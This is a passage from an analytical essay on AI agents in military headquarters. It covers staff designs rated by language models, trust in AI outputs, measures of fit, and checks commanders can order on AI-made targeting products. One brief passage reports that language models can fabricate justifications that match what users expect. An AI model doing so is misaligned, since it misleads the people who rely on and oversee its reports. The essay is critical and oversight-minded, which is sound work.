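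In the Relational Staff, based on the work of the sociologist Harrison White, AI agents replace the staff sections altogether. Several clusters of agents, each covering intelligence, fires, logistics and other staff functions, run complete planning cycles within seconds. A human "switcher", probably the commander, compares their plans. One cluster might plan a defence that uses the terrain to funnel the enemy into artillery fire, while another plans an attack to disrupt the enemy first. This design needs the fewest people, but it is also the most demanding for them, because a commander without enough experience will not know what to ask the clusters for.

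The Adaptive Staff draws on another American sociologist, Andrew Abbott. If the commander wants a defence along a ridge and a river, a small staff develops it with a planning agent that uses doctrine, history and military theory. Operations agents then adjust the plan to the troops' readiness, their supplies and the enemy's likely routes, and send their corrections back to the planning agent. This creates two feedback loops, one between people and agents and one among the agents, and every plan stays open to revision.

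Constant revision would disrupt subordinate units. Bell's battalions built their obstacles at Fort Polk because they had a finished order 72 hours ahead. If the planning agent shifted the defensive line whenever a fuel report changed, some of those obstacles would end up in the wrong place. Jensen and Strohmeyer also worry that agents may delay action while they wait for updates, and they suggest rules for when the staff has enough feedback to act. Whoever writes those rules decides when planning stops, which is normally up to the commander.

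### The Taiwan scenarios and the scores

The study compared the designs in three campaigns from Chinese military doctrine, with Taiwan as the likely target. A joint blockade cuts the island's sea and air connections, a joint firepower strike hits command centres, logistics hubs and air defences with missiles and other weapons, and a joint landing campaign puts troops ashore by sea and air. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), a shorter account of the research, argues that any staff with AI agents should be able to cope with all three.

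The researchers loaded more than 200 texts on the theorists, the history of staffs, and American and Chinese doctrine into Donovan, the Scale AI product that guessed movement times in the Army War College's game. They then gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a fixed series of prompts. The prompts tested each model's understanding of a theorist, then had it work out a staff design from the theory, list the design's strengths and weaknesses, and assess how the design would perform in each campaign. Officers with more than ten years' service discussed the results in three workshops of about ten people each, but the models produced the scores. Each design received 90 scores, or ten per model per scenario if the researchers divided them evenly.

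| Average score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Firepower strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff because its feedback loops should let it reorganize under cyber and electronic attack, and because it offers China no single set of valuable targets. It also depends less on a handful of switchers than the Relational Staff does.

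The study's summary ranks the Adaptive Staff highest across all models and scenarios, but the Relational Staff clearly scored higher in the landing scenario. The Adaptive Staff's three scenario scores also average about 4.23, not the reported 4.39. One of the figures may be a misprint, but the Adaptive Staff leads overall either way. The study also makes a case for the Relational Staff in the first days of a blockade. It cites the Soviet submarine commanders who held back during the Cuban Missile Crisis and suggests that human switchers might similarly keep a local clash from growing into a war. The best design may therefore depend on the campaign.

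### No human staff in the comparison

The models rated written descriptions of staff designs that models had helped to write. No present-day staff or working staff of agents planned against the scenarios, so the researchers did not compare agent staffs with human staffs. They nevertheless list as a key finding that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster than larger legacy organizations".

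The study reports statistically significant differences between the designs. Its test, analysis of variance, checks whether the gaps between group averages are larger than the scatter within the groups would predict. The result shows that the models rated one description above the others fairly consistently. Repeating a prompt measures how stable a model's ratings are but gives no evidence of how a staff would perform in a war. All three models were presumably trained on a great deal of writing that praises feedback and flexibility, so their agreement is weak corroboration. Because "adaptive" is itself a favorable word, giving the designs neutral names would have been an easy way to check whether the wording influenced the ratings.

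The workshops added human judgment, but the officers discussed the models' results and did not plan a campaign themselves. Jensen and Strohmeyer fairly call the results "only illustrative" and want the Pentagon to run real experiments. The summary page for their study, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, names the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office as the sponsor and lists Strohmeyer as director of agentic warfare at Scale AI, which sells Donovan. A comparison by people with no stake in the product would be stronger evidence.

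Military Strategy Magazine identifies two premises behind proposals of this kind. The first is that language models are suitable for planning at the operational and strategic levels. The second is that a staff built only on language models can handle the art of war as well as its science. Donovan's troubles with movement times and resource limits count against the first premise, though route planners and calculators may fix much of that. Better tools would help less with the second, given the choices that Denzel found language models do not make.

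### Shrinking the part that produces information

*The Machine Staff*, which War on the Rocks published in October 2026, is more selective. It proposes shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and leaving largely intact the part that coordinates the information and is accountable for it.

The article starts with the running estimate, a section's continually updated assessment of its field. A logistics section's estimate might state how many days of fuel remain and what the force can do with them. Gathering such figures and putting them on slides takes many hours and little judgment, so the article proposes automating this work first. Synthesizing intelligence and developing courses of action are harder to automate because they require interpretation, but they also involve constant comparison and updating, which software does well.

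According to the article, a larger staff is harder to coordinate because each new specialty, such as cyber or space, has to reconcile its work with every other. Nine sections make 36 pairs, and eleven make 55. Software can keep the figures consistent across all of them, but when two sections want the same aircraft, someone still has to decide which one gets it.

War on the Rocks argues that just giving every section an AI assistant would miss the opportunity, and that cuts should fall hardest on those who produce information and lightest on those with the expertise to challenge it. These are often the same people. The analyst who noticed in 2019 that the Minab site had changed was doing production work, looking through possible targets in Iran. If an organization had automated that job and kept the later reviewers, who relied on the label, it would have lost the person who saw the problem.

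Production work also trains the officers who will later do the challenging. A headquarters that cuts its junior analysts may find the savings attractive for several years before it runs short of senior ones. Pfaff retells a story about the prehistoric Natufian people that fits this risk. They learned that a gazelle herd could survive with only a few males, so they hunted the males, largest first. The gazelles grew smaller with each generation until the herd was no longer a useful source of food.

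The Pentagon has already begun to automate some of this production with Agent Network, a system it launched in June 2026 under its AI Acceleration Strategy. War on the Rocks reports that the system continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. That brief description does not specify what makes a finding important enough to become an option. A commander who sees only the options cannot tell what the software left out. The pace could also be a problem, since even one option a minute would mean 600 in a ten-hour shift.

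The article proposes that the Pentagon designate one headquarters to test alternative staff designs that use AI. Jensen and Strohmeyer want a larger programme, with outside evaluators, annual reports to Congress and several years of war games that test competing designs on the same scenarios. Either version would need a conventional staff for comparison. Without one, a success would be as hard to interpret as Bell's at Fort Polk. The organizers should also cut the network for a day, remove a section chief and give both staffs false reports, because a small staff is most likely to fail under those conditions.

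### Small command posts and lost experts

Survival is a good reason to want a smaller headquarters. Drones and long-range missiles can now find and destroy large command posts, and a smaller staff needs less equipment and gives off fewer radio signals. According to War on the Rocks, Army planners are already redesigning command posts to be dispersed and mobile, partly following the example of Ukrainian forces.

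Dispersing a staff can protect a headquarters from losing all its experts in a field, however, while shrinking the staff can undo much of that protection. Suppose a headquarters has three engineers in one command post, and the enemy has a 20 percent chance of destroying it. The headquarters then has a 20 percent chance of losing all three. If each engineer sits in a separate post with the same independent risk, the chance of losing all three falls to 0.8 percent. If the headquarters instead keeps only one engineer, in a post so small that the risk drops to 10 percent, it is still about 12 times as likely to be left without an engineer as the dispersed headquarters with three.

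The dispersed engineers and the agents both need a network, which an enemy can jam or locate. Jensen and Strohmeyer doubt that the Pentagon has enough computing power for agents even in peacetime, and they recommend equipment that can process data locally when the connection fails. Without it, a five-person post that constantly exchanged data with a distant computing centre might be as easy to find as a much larger post that rarely transmitted.

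A small staff also makes each member a more valuable target. According to the study, China would likely use jamming and false data against the switchers of a Relational Staff, and perhaps blackmail or assassinate them before a war begins.

A headquarters that has cut too many analysts also has few people left to question an intelligence picture based on decoys. The War on the Rocks article argues that China is already taking this risk, because Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision-support partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses among officers. The article recommends that the United States deceive such headquarters rather than copy them.

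### Track records and experience

Officers on a staff of any size need a reason to trust what the software produces. Pfaff considers the usual reasons, the system's record and the user's own experience, insufficient for plans and for forecasts of what an enemy will do.

Philosophers call the first approach computational reliabilism. It bases trust in a model on four indicators: tests that the model is correct and gives accurate results, its robustness under varied conditions, its history of success and failure, and expert judgment. This works reasonably well for a classifier, because an analyst can check the result against the image. Even so, a good record can mislead. In a well-known case, a classifier that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves was detecting snow in the background.

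There is no fact to check a plan against before the operation, and the plan's outcome is ambiguous afterwards. The record also comes from past conditions, which an enemy is trying to change. A system can be right without being useful, for instance if it counts the enemy's field kitchens correctly but misses the artillery.

Experience has the drawback of favouring familiar plans. Pfaff cites General Ulysses S. Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in the American Civil War. Grant left his supply lines behind, crossed the Mississippi River without a protected line of retreat and manoeuvred between two enemy forces. All of this went against accepted principles, and his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman did not see the possibilities Grant saw, but Vicksburg fell. If software had proposed the plan, experienced officers would probably have rejected it. Pfaff concedes that Grant may simply have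 gambled under political pressure, and one lucky gamble would be a poor reason to accept strange plans from a machine. But neither general had a way to measure in advance whether the plan was inspired or reckless.

The criticism of track records goes too far for some forecasts. A single forecast can be wrong and still have been reasonable, as when an analyst says a supply depot is probably in a certain wood and it turns out to be elsewhere. A long series is easier to judge. If a model gives a 70 percent probability to each of 100 events and about 70 of them happen, its probabilities have been informative. A headquarters could collect such a record within weeks for questions like whether a battery will move by morning, but not for campaign plans, which are few and change the situation they were written for.

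### Three kinds of fit

Pfaff therefore proposes to judge the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures by how well it fits its environment. He takes the idea from biology. A mosquito perceives far less than a human, but it senses what it needs to survive. By the same reasoning, a headquarters needs a picture that lets it act and adapt better than its enemy, even if that picture is incomplete or uncertain.

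Representational fit is how well the system perceives the situation and presents it in a form people can understand. Inferential fit is how well it generates, tests and refines plausible explanations. Adaptive fit is how well it turns those explanations into decisions and improves them through feedback. The monograph's fifth part gives 13 measures.

| Kind of fit | Measure | What the staff would judge |
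|---|---|---|
| Representational | Fidelity | Whether the picture matches the situation at a useful level of detail |
| Representational | Efficiency and survivability | How much power and bandwidth the picture costs, and what signals it gives off |
| Representational | Scalability and flexibility | How easily the system takes in new data and connects the foundational, contextual and situational layers |
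| Representational | Anomaly and trend detection | How many real anomalies it flags, and how many false ones |
| Representational | Uncertainty representation | How clearly it shows the limits of what the data support |
| Representational | Intelligibility | Whether its output helps people understand the situation |
| Inferential | Plausibility | How well a hypothesis explains the evidence compared with its rivals |
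| Inferential | Coherence | Whether the hypothesis contradicts itself, doctrine or other knowledge |
| Inferential | Contextual fit | Whether it rests on the factors that matter now, or on old correlations |
| Inferential | Action-guiding value | Whether it reduces uncertainty enough for the commander to act |
| Adaptive | Output quality | Whether the resulting decisions are appropriate, correct, timely and consistent with the intended outcome |
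| Adaptive | Feedback responsiveness | How well the system learns from results while conditions change |
| Adaptive | Reassessment capacity | Whether it can produce new options, weigh competing goals and anticipate side effects |

Inferential fit depends on abduction, a form of reasoning that starts with something surprising and proposes the most plausible explanation as a hypothesis to test. Deduction guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true, and induction generalizes from repeated observations. Pfaff thinks commanders use abduction constantly, because they have to act before they know what the enemy intends.

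### The vehicles in the valley

His opening example can show how the measures would work. Oddly spaced armoured vehicles in a valley might be a feint or a screen for air defences. The soldiers adjust the model to search for radio and radar signals, supply vehicles and communications that would support either explanation, while the model searches earlier reports for a precedent.

The map must have enough fidelity to show the spacing between the vehicles. If the software reduced them to one "armoured company" symbol, the map would be tidy but would no longer show the anomaly.

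For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of a model's flags that are right, with recall, the share of real anomalies that it flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 real anomalies occur in a month. One model raises 40 flags, and 16 are correct, so it has 40 percent precision and 80 percent recall. Another raises ten flags, and eight are correct, so it has 80 percent precision and 40 percent recall. Both have an F1 score of about 0.53, but the first produces 24 false alarms for analysts to investigate, while the second misses 12 real anomalies. A commander who fears a surprise attack would prefer the first model, so the staff should report precision and recall separately.

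Officers measure plausibility by listing rival hypotheses, including the possibility that nothing unusual is happening. They score how well each one explains the evidence and give some evidence more weight. In this invented example, 1 means the hypothesis explains the evidence, 0 means it has no bearing on the evidence, and −1 means the evidence contradicts it.

| Evidence | Feint | Screen for air defences | Nothing unusual |
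|---|---|---|---|
| Odd spacing | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Radar signals behind the vehicles | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Very few supply trucks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The feint and the screen are tied. If the officers decide that the radar signals should count double, the screen leads by three to two. But an enemy can fake these signals with a cheap transmitter on a trailer, and an officer who suspects this would lower the weight. The scoring makes the disagreement easier to see, but people still have to settle it.

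The action-guiding measure combines the other inferential scores and compares them with the commander's threshold for acting, which depends on the action. A tie may be enough to send a drone for a closer look but far too little to fire scarce rockets. If the drone finds only a transmitter on a trailer, the feint becomes more likely, and the staff should trust radar signals in that valley less next time. Adaptive fit concerns whether the staff and the model make that change. Pfaff would have the staff rescore every measure in each cycle and track how the scores change.

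### What a staff can measure before a war

Much of representational fit can be tested in peacetime. Engineers can measure a command post's emissions, testers can plant known anomalies in exercise data, and instructors can ask officers to explain the situation after looking at the display. Plausibility scores from an exercise also have some value, because the opposing commander can say afterwards what he intended.

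Adaptive fit is harder to assess. Pfaff accepts that nobody can fully assess a decision until someone has carried it out. He also defines a good-enough fit as one that is better than any competitor's, and nobody can observe how quickly an enemy headquarters learns until they fight it. A capable opposing force can stand in for that enemy, but only to the extent that the two are alike. The monograph sets no passing scores and rates no actual system, so for now a commander could use the 13 measures to organize a review but not to certify a product.

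Two of the standards also conflict with the argument for them. Coherence favors hypotheses that agree with doctrine, so a similar standard for plans would have counted against Grant's. Pfaff also adopts "cognitive resonance", which the researchers who proposed it define as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that told a commander what he already believed would score close to 1, yet Pfaff had objected that trust based on experience reinforces existing biases.

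The most useful warning during a war may come from a simpler check that he mentions when discussing uncertainty. Software can count how often incoming data fall outside the range of the model's training data. When Maven's models moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines, this count might have risen as soon as the first jungle images arrived, before anyone had checked the models' detections. The count would not reveal an enemy who uses a familiar formation for a new purpose.

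### Who knows, and who answers

Measures of fit describe a whole system, but a court or a superior officer will ask a person to explain what happened. The philosophical dispute over who knows something therefore has practical consequences. Pfaff illustrates the dispute with John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who understands no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Hutchins says the room as a whole knows Chinese, but on Giere and Moffatt's view it only produces knowledge for people to hold.

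People can know something without having helped produce the knowledge. Giere and Moffatt point out that most people learn a system's results from authenticated reports. They can know the same thing as a participant, but with a different justification. An analyst may know there are air defences in the valley because she has examined the images, while the commander may know it because a competent analyst vouches for the report.

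That second justification is missing if agents wrote the report and nobody examined the evidence. In the Adaptive Staff, operations agents correct the planning agent's work without an officer in between, so a commander could receive a plan based on several conclusions that no person has vouched for. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend an audit trail that records how agents reach their recommendations. This would help an investigator afterwards, but it would help the commander only if someone had the time and skill to read it before the decision.

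Giere and Moffatt's position rules out the excuse that the system knew, but it does not settle how much a commander should answer for. Pfaff warns that the present standard, which holds commanders responsible for what they should have known, could discourage them from using software they cannot fully understand. Pfaff also warns that holding them responsible only for what they could know would risk letting people blame human failures on an opaque machine.

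One compromise is to hold commanders responsible for the checks they arranged and the warnings they received. That standard would require a commander in the Minab case to explain why a building with an old database entry stayed on the target list when nobody had looked at a current image of it, but not to explain how Maven ranks targets.

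## Five questions a commander must ask about a machine-made product

A commander who is accountable for the checks on a product needs to know which checks to order. The product may be a box on a map, a ranked list of targets, a summary of the night's reports or a draft order, and the commander usually cannot see how the software made it. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests that commanders ask about a system's scope, its data, and how people and software work together. Those questions suit a decision about whether to adopt a system. An officer who has to approve one of its products at four in the morning needs narrower questions, and someone on the staff needs to keep the records needed to answer them.

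*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out similar policy questions that legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and civilian harm. But only people inside the headquarters can ask about a particular product before anyone acts on it.

### What data did the developers train the system on?

A model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may do badly on floods in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Probasco and colleagues use this example to explain why AI systems tend to fail in settings unlike their training data. Conditions can also change within the same place. In 2020, models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail because the pandemic had changed people's habits. War changes habits too, so a model of normal traffic around a port may be out of date by the second day of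 a war.

The people who label training data also decide what each category means. In Gaza, Lavender's data science team reportedly counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, and more examples labelled the same way would not have corrected that. A commander should ask how the labellers defined the category on the screen. If they counted any building with three antennas as a command post, the classifier will mislabel many city buildings as command posts.

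Real examples of combat are scarce, so developers sometimes add simulated ones. This works well for a missile's flight, because engineers understand the physics and can test the simulation against real launches. Probasco and colleagues are more doubtful about simulated human decisions, since nobody has an equally good model of how people choose. A system that predicts where an enemy brigade will withdraw deserves more suspicion if most of the withdrawals it learned from were simulated.

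The answer to this question is in the dataset description. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), requires programmes to document how they prepared their datasets and the quality, suitability and limits of the data. A staff could work from a one-page version listing the places, seasons, sensors, number of examples in each category, labelling rules and share of simulated data. The developer or the government programme office holds the full record, but the chief of the imagery analysts should keep the short one and be able to explain it.

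The manual does not apply to generative AI, and companies that sell language models seldom describe their training text in detail. For a drafted order or summary, the staff can at least state which documents it gave the model and whether anyone has tried the model on similar work.

If the description lists no snow scenes and it is snowing, an empty screen is not evidence that a valley is empty. If nobody can find the description, the staff can run its own trial, in which an analyst marks the vehicles in 200 fresh local images by hand and the section compares those marks with the classifier's. Until the trial is done, people should search the most important images themselves.

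### What information is missing from this product?

A blank patch on the map can result from information missing either at training or at the time of use. A classifier trained on desert images may miss a launcher under trees because its training data included no such examples. A classifier trained on thousands of forest images may also show nothing, because cloud has covered the valley. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations*, a legal analysis from West Point, notes that AI is highly sensitive to the quality of both its training data and the data it receives in use.

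The repairs also differ. Developers fill a gap in training by collecting and labelling new images and retraining the model, which can take weeks, while a single drone flight may fill a gap at the time of use. An officer who confuses the two gaps could send a drone to photograph a forest for a classifier that cannot interpret images of forests, or suspend a good classifier that lacked only a fresh image.

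Too much data from one place can also distort a product. Probasco and colleagues warn that a single sensor may flood the system with data from one area while units with poor communications report little. For example, a drone in the north might send an image every minute while a patrol in the south gets through by radio twice a day. After 12 hours the system holds 720 northern images and one southern report. A summary that gives each area space in proportion to its data will be almost entirely about the north, even if the enemy is in the south.

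To answer the question, the staff needs a list of connected sources, with the time of the latest data from each, and a list of relevant sources that are not connected. Software can produce the first list. People have to write the second, because the software has no record of a spreadsheet or an archive that nobody linked to it. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 remark sat in a tool with no link to the target database, so a list of connected sources would have left out that tool and still looked complete. The collection manager knows which sensors covered which areas, the network officers know what is connected, and each section chief knows what the section still keeps in its own files.

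The map should also distinguish areas searched without result from areas nobody searched. Most displays could do this with shading if the system stores where each sensor was pointing as well as what it detected.

Summaries by language models need a different check. If a model receives 400 reports and cites 35, a junior analyst can read a random 20 of the other 365 to see whether the model dropped anything important. Even if about 50 of those 365 were important, the sample would miss all of them about 5% of the time. A clean sample therefore suggests that the model didn't drop important reports on a large scale, but it is weak evidence that the model didn't drop a single vital one. To guard against that, the staff can search all 400 for the subjects the commander cares about most, such as chemical weapons or a particular bridge.

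The commander should wait for a missing source when it is the one most likely to contradict the product. Some information is always missing, so a gap alone is no reason to wait. For a strike on a building, the source worth waiting for might be a recent image or the list of protected sites. For a plan to move tanks, it might be the engineers' report on a bridge.

### How did the software rank the evidence?

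Ranking software usually scores each item on several criteria, multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The weights can affect the ranking as much as the facts do. In this invented case, a program compares two enemy rocket batteries by the threat they pose and how certain their locations are.

| | Threat (0–10) | Certainty of location (0–10) | Score with weights of 70% and 30% | Score with weights of 50% each |
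|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Battery B | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

Battery A ranks first if threat carries more than about 57 percent of the weight, and Battery B ranks first below that. A commander with plenty of rockets might accept A's uncertain location and fire at it, while one who is short of rockets would probably prefer B. The right weight therefore depends on the supply of rockets, which the commander knows and the programmer probably did not.

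The staff should record the weights, who set them and when, and should show the commander the items just below the cut. If the list has 20 targets, the commander should also see numbers 21 to 25, which show how small the margin was and can expose a bad weight. For example, if four of those five are air-defence radars and the air force plans to fly over the area tomorrow, the weights probably undervalue radars.

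A threshold needs the same record. One of the Israeli officers said that his unit attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, so a commander should ask what the current value is and when it last changed. For target lists, the fire support coordinator is the natural person to ask, since he chairs the group that drafts the high-payoff target list. He may need the engineer who built the ranking to explain what a criterion such as "certainty" measures.

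Some rankings are too fragile to use even with sensible weights. Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, testified about such systems on September 16, 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). He said they work by statistical inference and warned that small changes in the input can alter the output (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

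A staff can test for this fragility in a few minutes by removing one minor report, or moving a suspected position by 50 metres, and running the ranking again. If the first and fourth items change places, they are in effect tied, and an officer should choose between them on other grounds.

Probasco and colleagues caution that a language model asked why it put one option first can fabricate a justification, and that these justifications tend to match what the user expects to hear. Research they cite found that such explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. The staff will learn more by giving the model the same reports in a different order and checking whether its recommendation changes.

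The commander should hold off on using a ranked list if nobody knows who set its weights, or if the weights were set before the latest change in priorities. For example, if a division switches from attack to defence at noon, it should stop using the weights set that morning.

### Under what conditions have testers validated the system?

A detector scans 10,000 objects, of which 200 are missile launchers. It finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else.

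| | Launchers | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or about 27 percent, are right. The share is low because harmless objects far outnumber real targets, as with the Patriot's alerts, not because the detector is especially bad.

The same detector could look much better in a test, because developers often use test sets with many examples of the object they care about. If half the 10,000 objects had been launchers, the detector would have made 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, and 95 percent of its flags would have been right. That figure would be accurate for the test, but a commander who expected it in the field would be badly wrong.

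The share of flags that are right also falls as a campaign succeeds. Once the force has destroyed 180 of the launchers and 20 remain among 10,000 objects, the detector will flag about 18 launchers and 499 other objects, so fewer than 4 percent of its flags will be right. An approval from the first week of a war should therefore lapse when the number of real targets has fallen sharply.

A second sensor can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it has the same error rates and examines only the 670 flagged objects, it will flag 162 launchers and about 25 false alarms, so 87 percent of the objects flagged twice will be launchers. It will also miss another 18 launchers. But if developers trained both detectors on the same images and both mistake the same type of fuel truck for a launcher, the second adds much less.

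Test results are useful to a commander only if the tests resembled the operation. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) defines operational testing as measuring whether a system can accomplish a mission when representative personnel use it in the planned environment. CNAS (2024) recommends test data from conditions as close as possible to deployment. To keep developers from tuning a model to its test, the Pentagon's manual requires testers to hold an independent dataset that developers never see and that shares no examples with the development data. The dataset should include unfamiliar scenes and allow for erroneous inputs.

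Nobody can test every combination of terrain, weather, sensor and enemy behaviour. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, acknowledges in slides on the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook for testing AI that comprehensive testing "is no longer feasible" for many such systems. Evaluators will instead have to describe a system's capabilities, limitations and risks beyond the conditions they tested. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. If she is right, a commander should be wary of any confident claim about untested conditions.

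The staff needs a table of test results with a row for each terrain, season, sensor and type of target. Maven's results differed between Afghanistan and the Philippines, and a single average would hide such a difference. Each row should also give the number of trials, because nine successes in ten is compatible with a true success rate as low as 56 percent, while 900 in 1,000 puts it close to 90 percent. The organization that ran the tests produces this table, and the officer responsible for the system in the headquarters should have it before the unit deploys.

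A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, proposes that the government accredit each model for specific uses instead of giving it a blanket approval. Such a certificate would be quick to read. It could, for instance, let analysts use a detector's output as a guide to where to look in forested terrain, but not as evidence for a strike there.

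The certificate should also cover the people using the system. Results from trained analysts working beside engineers may not hold for a reserve unit whose members got their accounts last month. CSET recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of units that use such systems.

When a machine produces a plan, often nobody will have validated the system for that task. The Pentagon's manual leaves out generative AI until testing methods mature. Testers can still validate parts of the job. If they found that a planning tool calculated 196 of 200 road movements correctly, that would justify some trust in its march times but none in its choice of main effort.

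When today's conditions are missing from the table, the commander can keep the system on and let analysts use its output as a hint about where to look, but they need evidence from elsewhere before anyone fires. The US Navy already restricts its Close-in Weapons System, a ship's last defence against missiles, in this way. The system can fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and by a well-known protocol. Probasco and colleagues want similar limits for decision-support systems. The commander would set the time, place and context of use, and could withdraw permission when conditions change.

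### How would an error travel from here?

One target may pass through five steps. Software identifies an object, fixes its position, links it to an enemy unit, ranks it against other targets and matches it with a weapon. If each step is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Five sections that each handle one step can all truthfully report 95 percent accuracy while almost a quarter of the finished products contain at least one mistake. Raising a single step to 99 percent increases the share of error-free products only to about 81 percent. Raising all five to 99 percent increases it to 95 percent. With every step still at 95 percent, a reviewer after each one who caught and corrected half the errors would bring the share to 88 percent.

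Not all of these mistakes would matter. A launcher filed under the wrong parent unit is still a launcher, but a wrong position can lead to a strike that kills people in the house next door. The steps may also not be independent, because a misidentified object is likely to get the wrong unit, rank and weapon. The calculation is most useful for finding the step whose errors do the most damage, so that the best reviewer can be assigned to it.

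Errors from a shared source are harder to notice, because they look like agreement. Suppose a building is equally likely to be a barracks or civilian. A database record lists it as a barracks, and records of that age are right 80 percent of the time for both kinds of building. The chance that it is a barracks is then 80 percent. If three independent sources of that quality all listed it as a barracks, the chance would rise above 98 percent. But if a threat estimate, a target file and a map overlay all list it as a barracks because they copied the same old record, they count as one piece of evidence, and the chance is still 80 percent.

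"How many sources support this?" is a useful question only if the staff counts original observations. Ten reports that quote one informant count as one observation, while two satellite images from different weeks count as two, even if both appear in one file.

A provenance log would let the staff count correctly. It should record the sources, dates and changes, and whether a person or a model made each change, because machine-written text can later be treated as evidence. This could have happened in the college exercise where the faculty fed a model's summaries back into the system. The log should also list every later product that used an entry. Otherwise, a clerk who corrects a wrong grid reference in the database will not know that an artillery unit received the old one an hour earlier.

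Civilian investigators already ask for part of this. FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* describes a US agency whose AI inputs and outputs may be used in court. When the agency acquires an AI tool, it considers whether investigators can audit the outputs and open the source documents. A military headquarters has less time than these investigators but at least as much reason to want access to the sources.

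Chapa's testimony also touched on later audits. If small changes in the input can alter the output, an auditor who reruns the system a month later with updated data may get a different answer and learn little about the first one. The log therefore has to preserve the original run's exact input, model version and settings, not just a screenshot.

The intelligence targeting officer can trace entries in the target database, and the section that issued a product should be able to trace the rest. A headquarters can test this by planting a harmless false entry, such as a nonexistent fuel depot, during an exercise. The staff then sees which products the entry reaches and how long it takes to remove it from all of them. If the depot is still on a battalion's map two days after it was deleted, real errors will linger there too.

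An untraced error matters more the later the staff would discover it. A logistics officer can usually correct a bad fuel forecast when the trucks run short the next morning, but the staff may not discover a bad target file until after the missile has landed. The commander should stop if the action is irreversible and the agreement behind it rests on a single old record. A harmless reconnaissance flight can go ahead if the only problem is an incomplete log.

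### Which answers a commander needs in advance

A commander does not have time to ask all five questions about every target. At one minute per question, 1,000 targets would take 83 hours. But most of the answers are the same for every product of a given system, so the staff can settle them before the operation.

| Subject | Settled before operations | Supplied with each product |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The dataset description and its known gaps | A warning if the scene is unlike the training data |
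| Missing information | The list of relevant sources that are not connected | The sources used and the date of the newest data from each |
| Ranking | Weights and thresholds that the commander has approved | The near misses and any change since that approval |
| Validation | Test results by condition and the permitted uses | A comparison of today's conditions with the tested ones |
| Error travel | A chart of which products feed which others | The number of independent original sources |

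Software could fill in most of the right-hand column from its own records and print it in a few lines at the top of a target file. Reviewers would then focus on exceptions, such as a target whose newest image is three years old or whose three supporting products share one source. If 60 of the 1,000 targets were exceptions and each took ten minutes to review, ten analysts could finish in an hour.

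Those numbers could easily be worse, as they may have been with the old Iranian records. The commander can prepare for this by deciding beforehand what happens to an exception that nobody has had time to examine. If such exceptions come off the list by default, a shortage of analysts produces a shorter list instead of the additional unchecked strikes that would result from leaving them on.

Senior officers also save time by learning how a system fails before they have to use it. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends involving senior decision-makers in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. For example, a general who has watched a detector mark 490 harmless objects as launchers will not need false alarms explained during a battle.

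Answers settled in advance go out of date. A contractor may replace the language model, a new sensor may produce images of a different quality, or the enemy may start parking decoys beside roads. Someone has to notice these changes and tell the commander which approvals no longer hold. CSET proposes giving part of that job to a "Responsible AI officer" in each unit, who would record flaws and user mistakes much as safety officers record accidents. Probasco and colleagues warn that organizations tend to respond to faster software by asking commanders to do more with fewer people. The officer will therefore need some authority, because suspending a detector while the target quota is rising will be unpopular.

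A few decisions leave no time to read even the lines at the top of a file. An air-defence crew with one minute to decide cannot read a provenance log, so the commander has to ask these questions before the watch begins, when deciding whether to allow the automatic mode that night, in that airspace, with friendly aircraft returning through it.

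## Where senior judgment enters: the rules and the cases compared

The law of armed conflict requires some of this checking. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its forces accept a similar duty. A 2016 US Central Command policy letter stressed taking all feasible precautions, according to a review of the Pentagon's work on civilian harm by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026).

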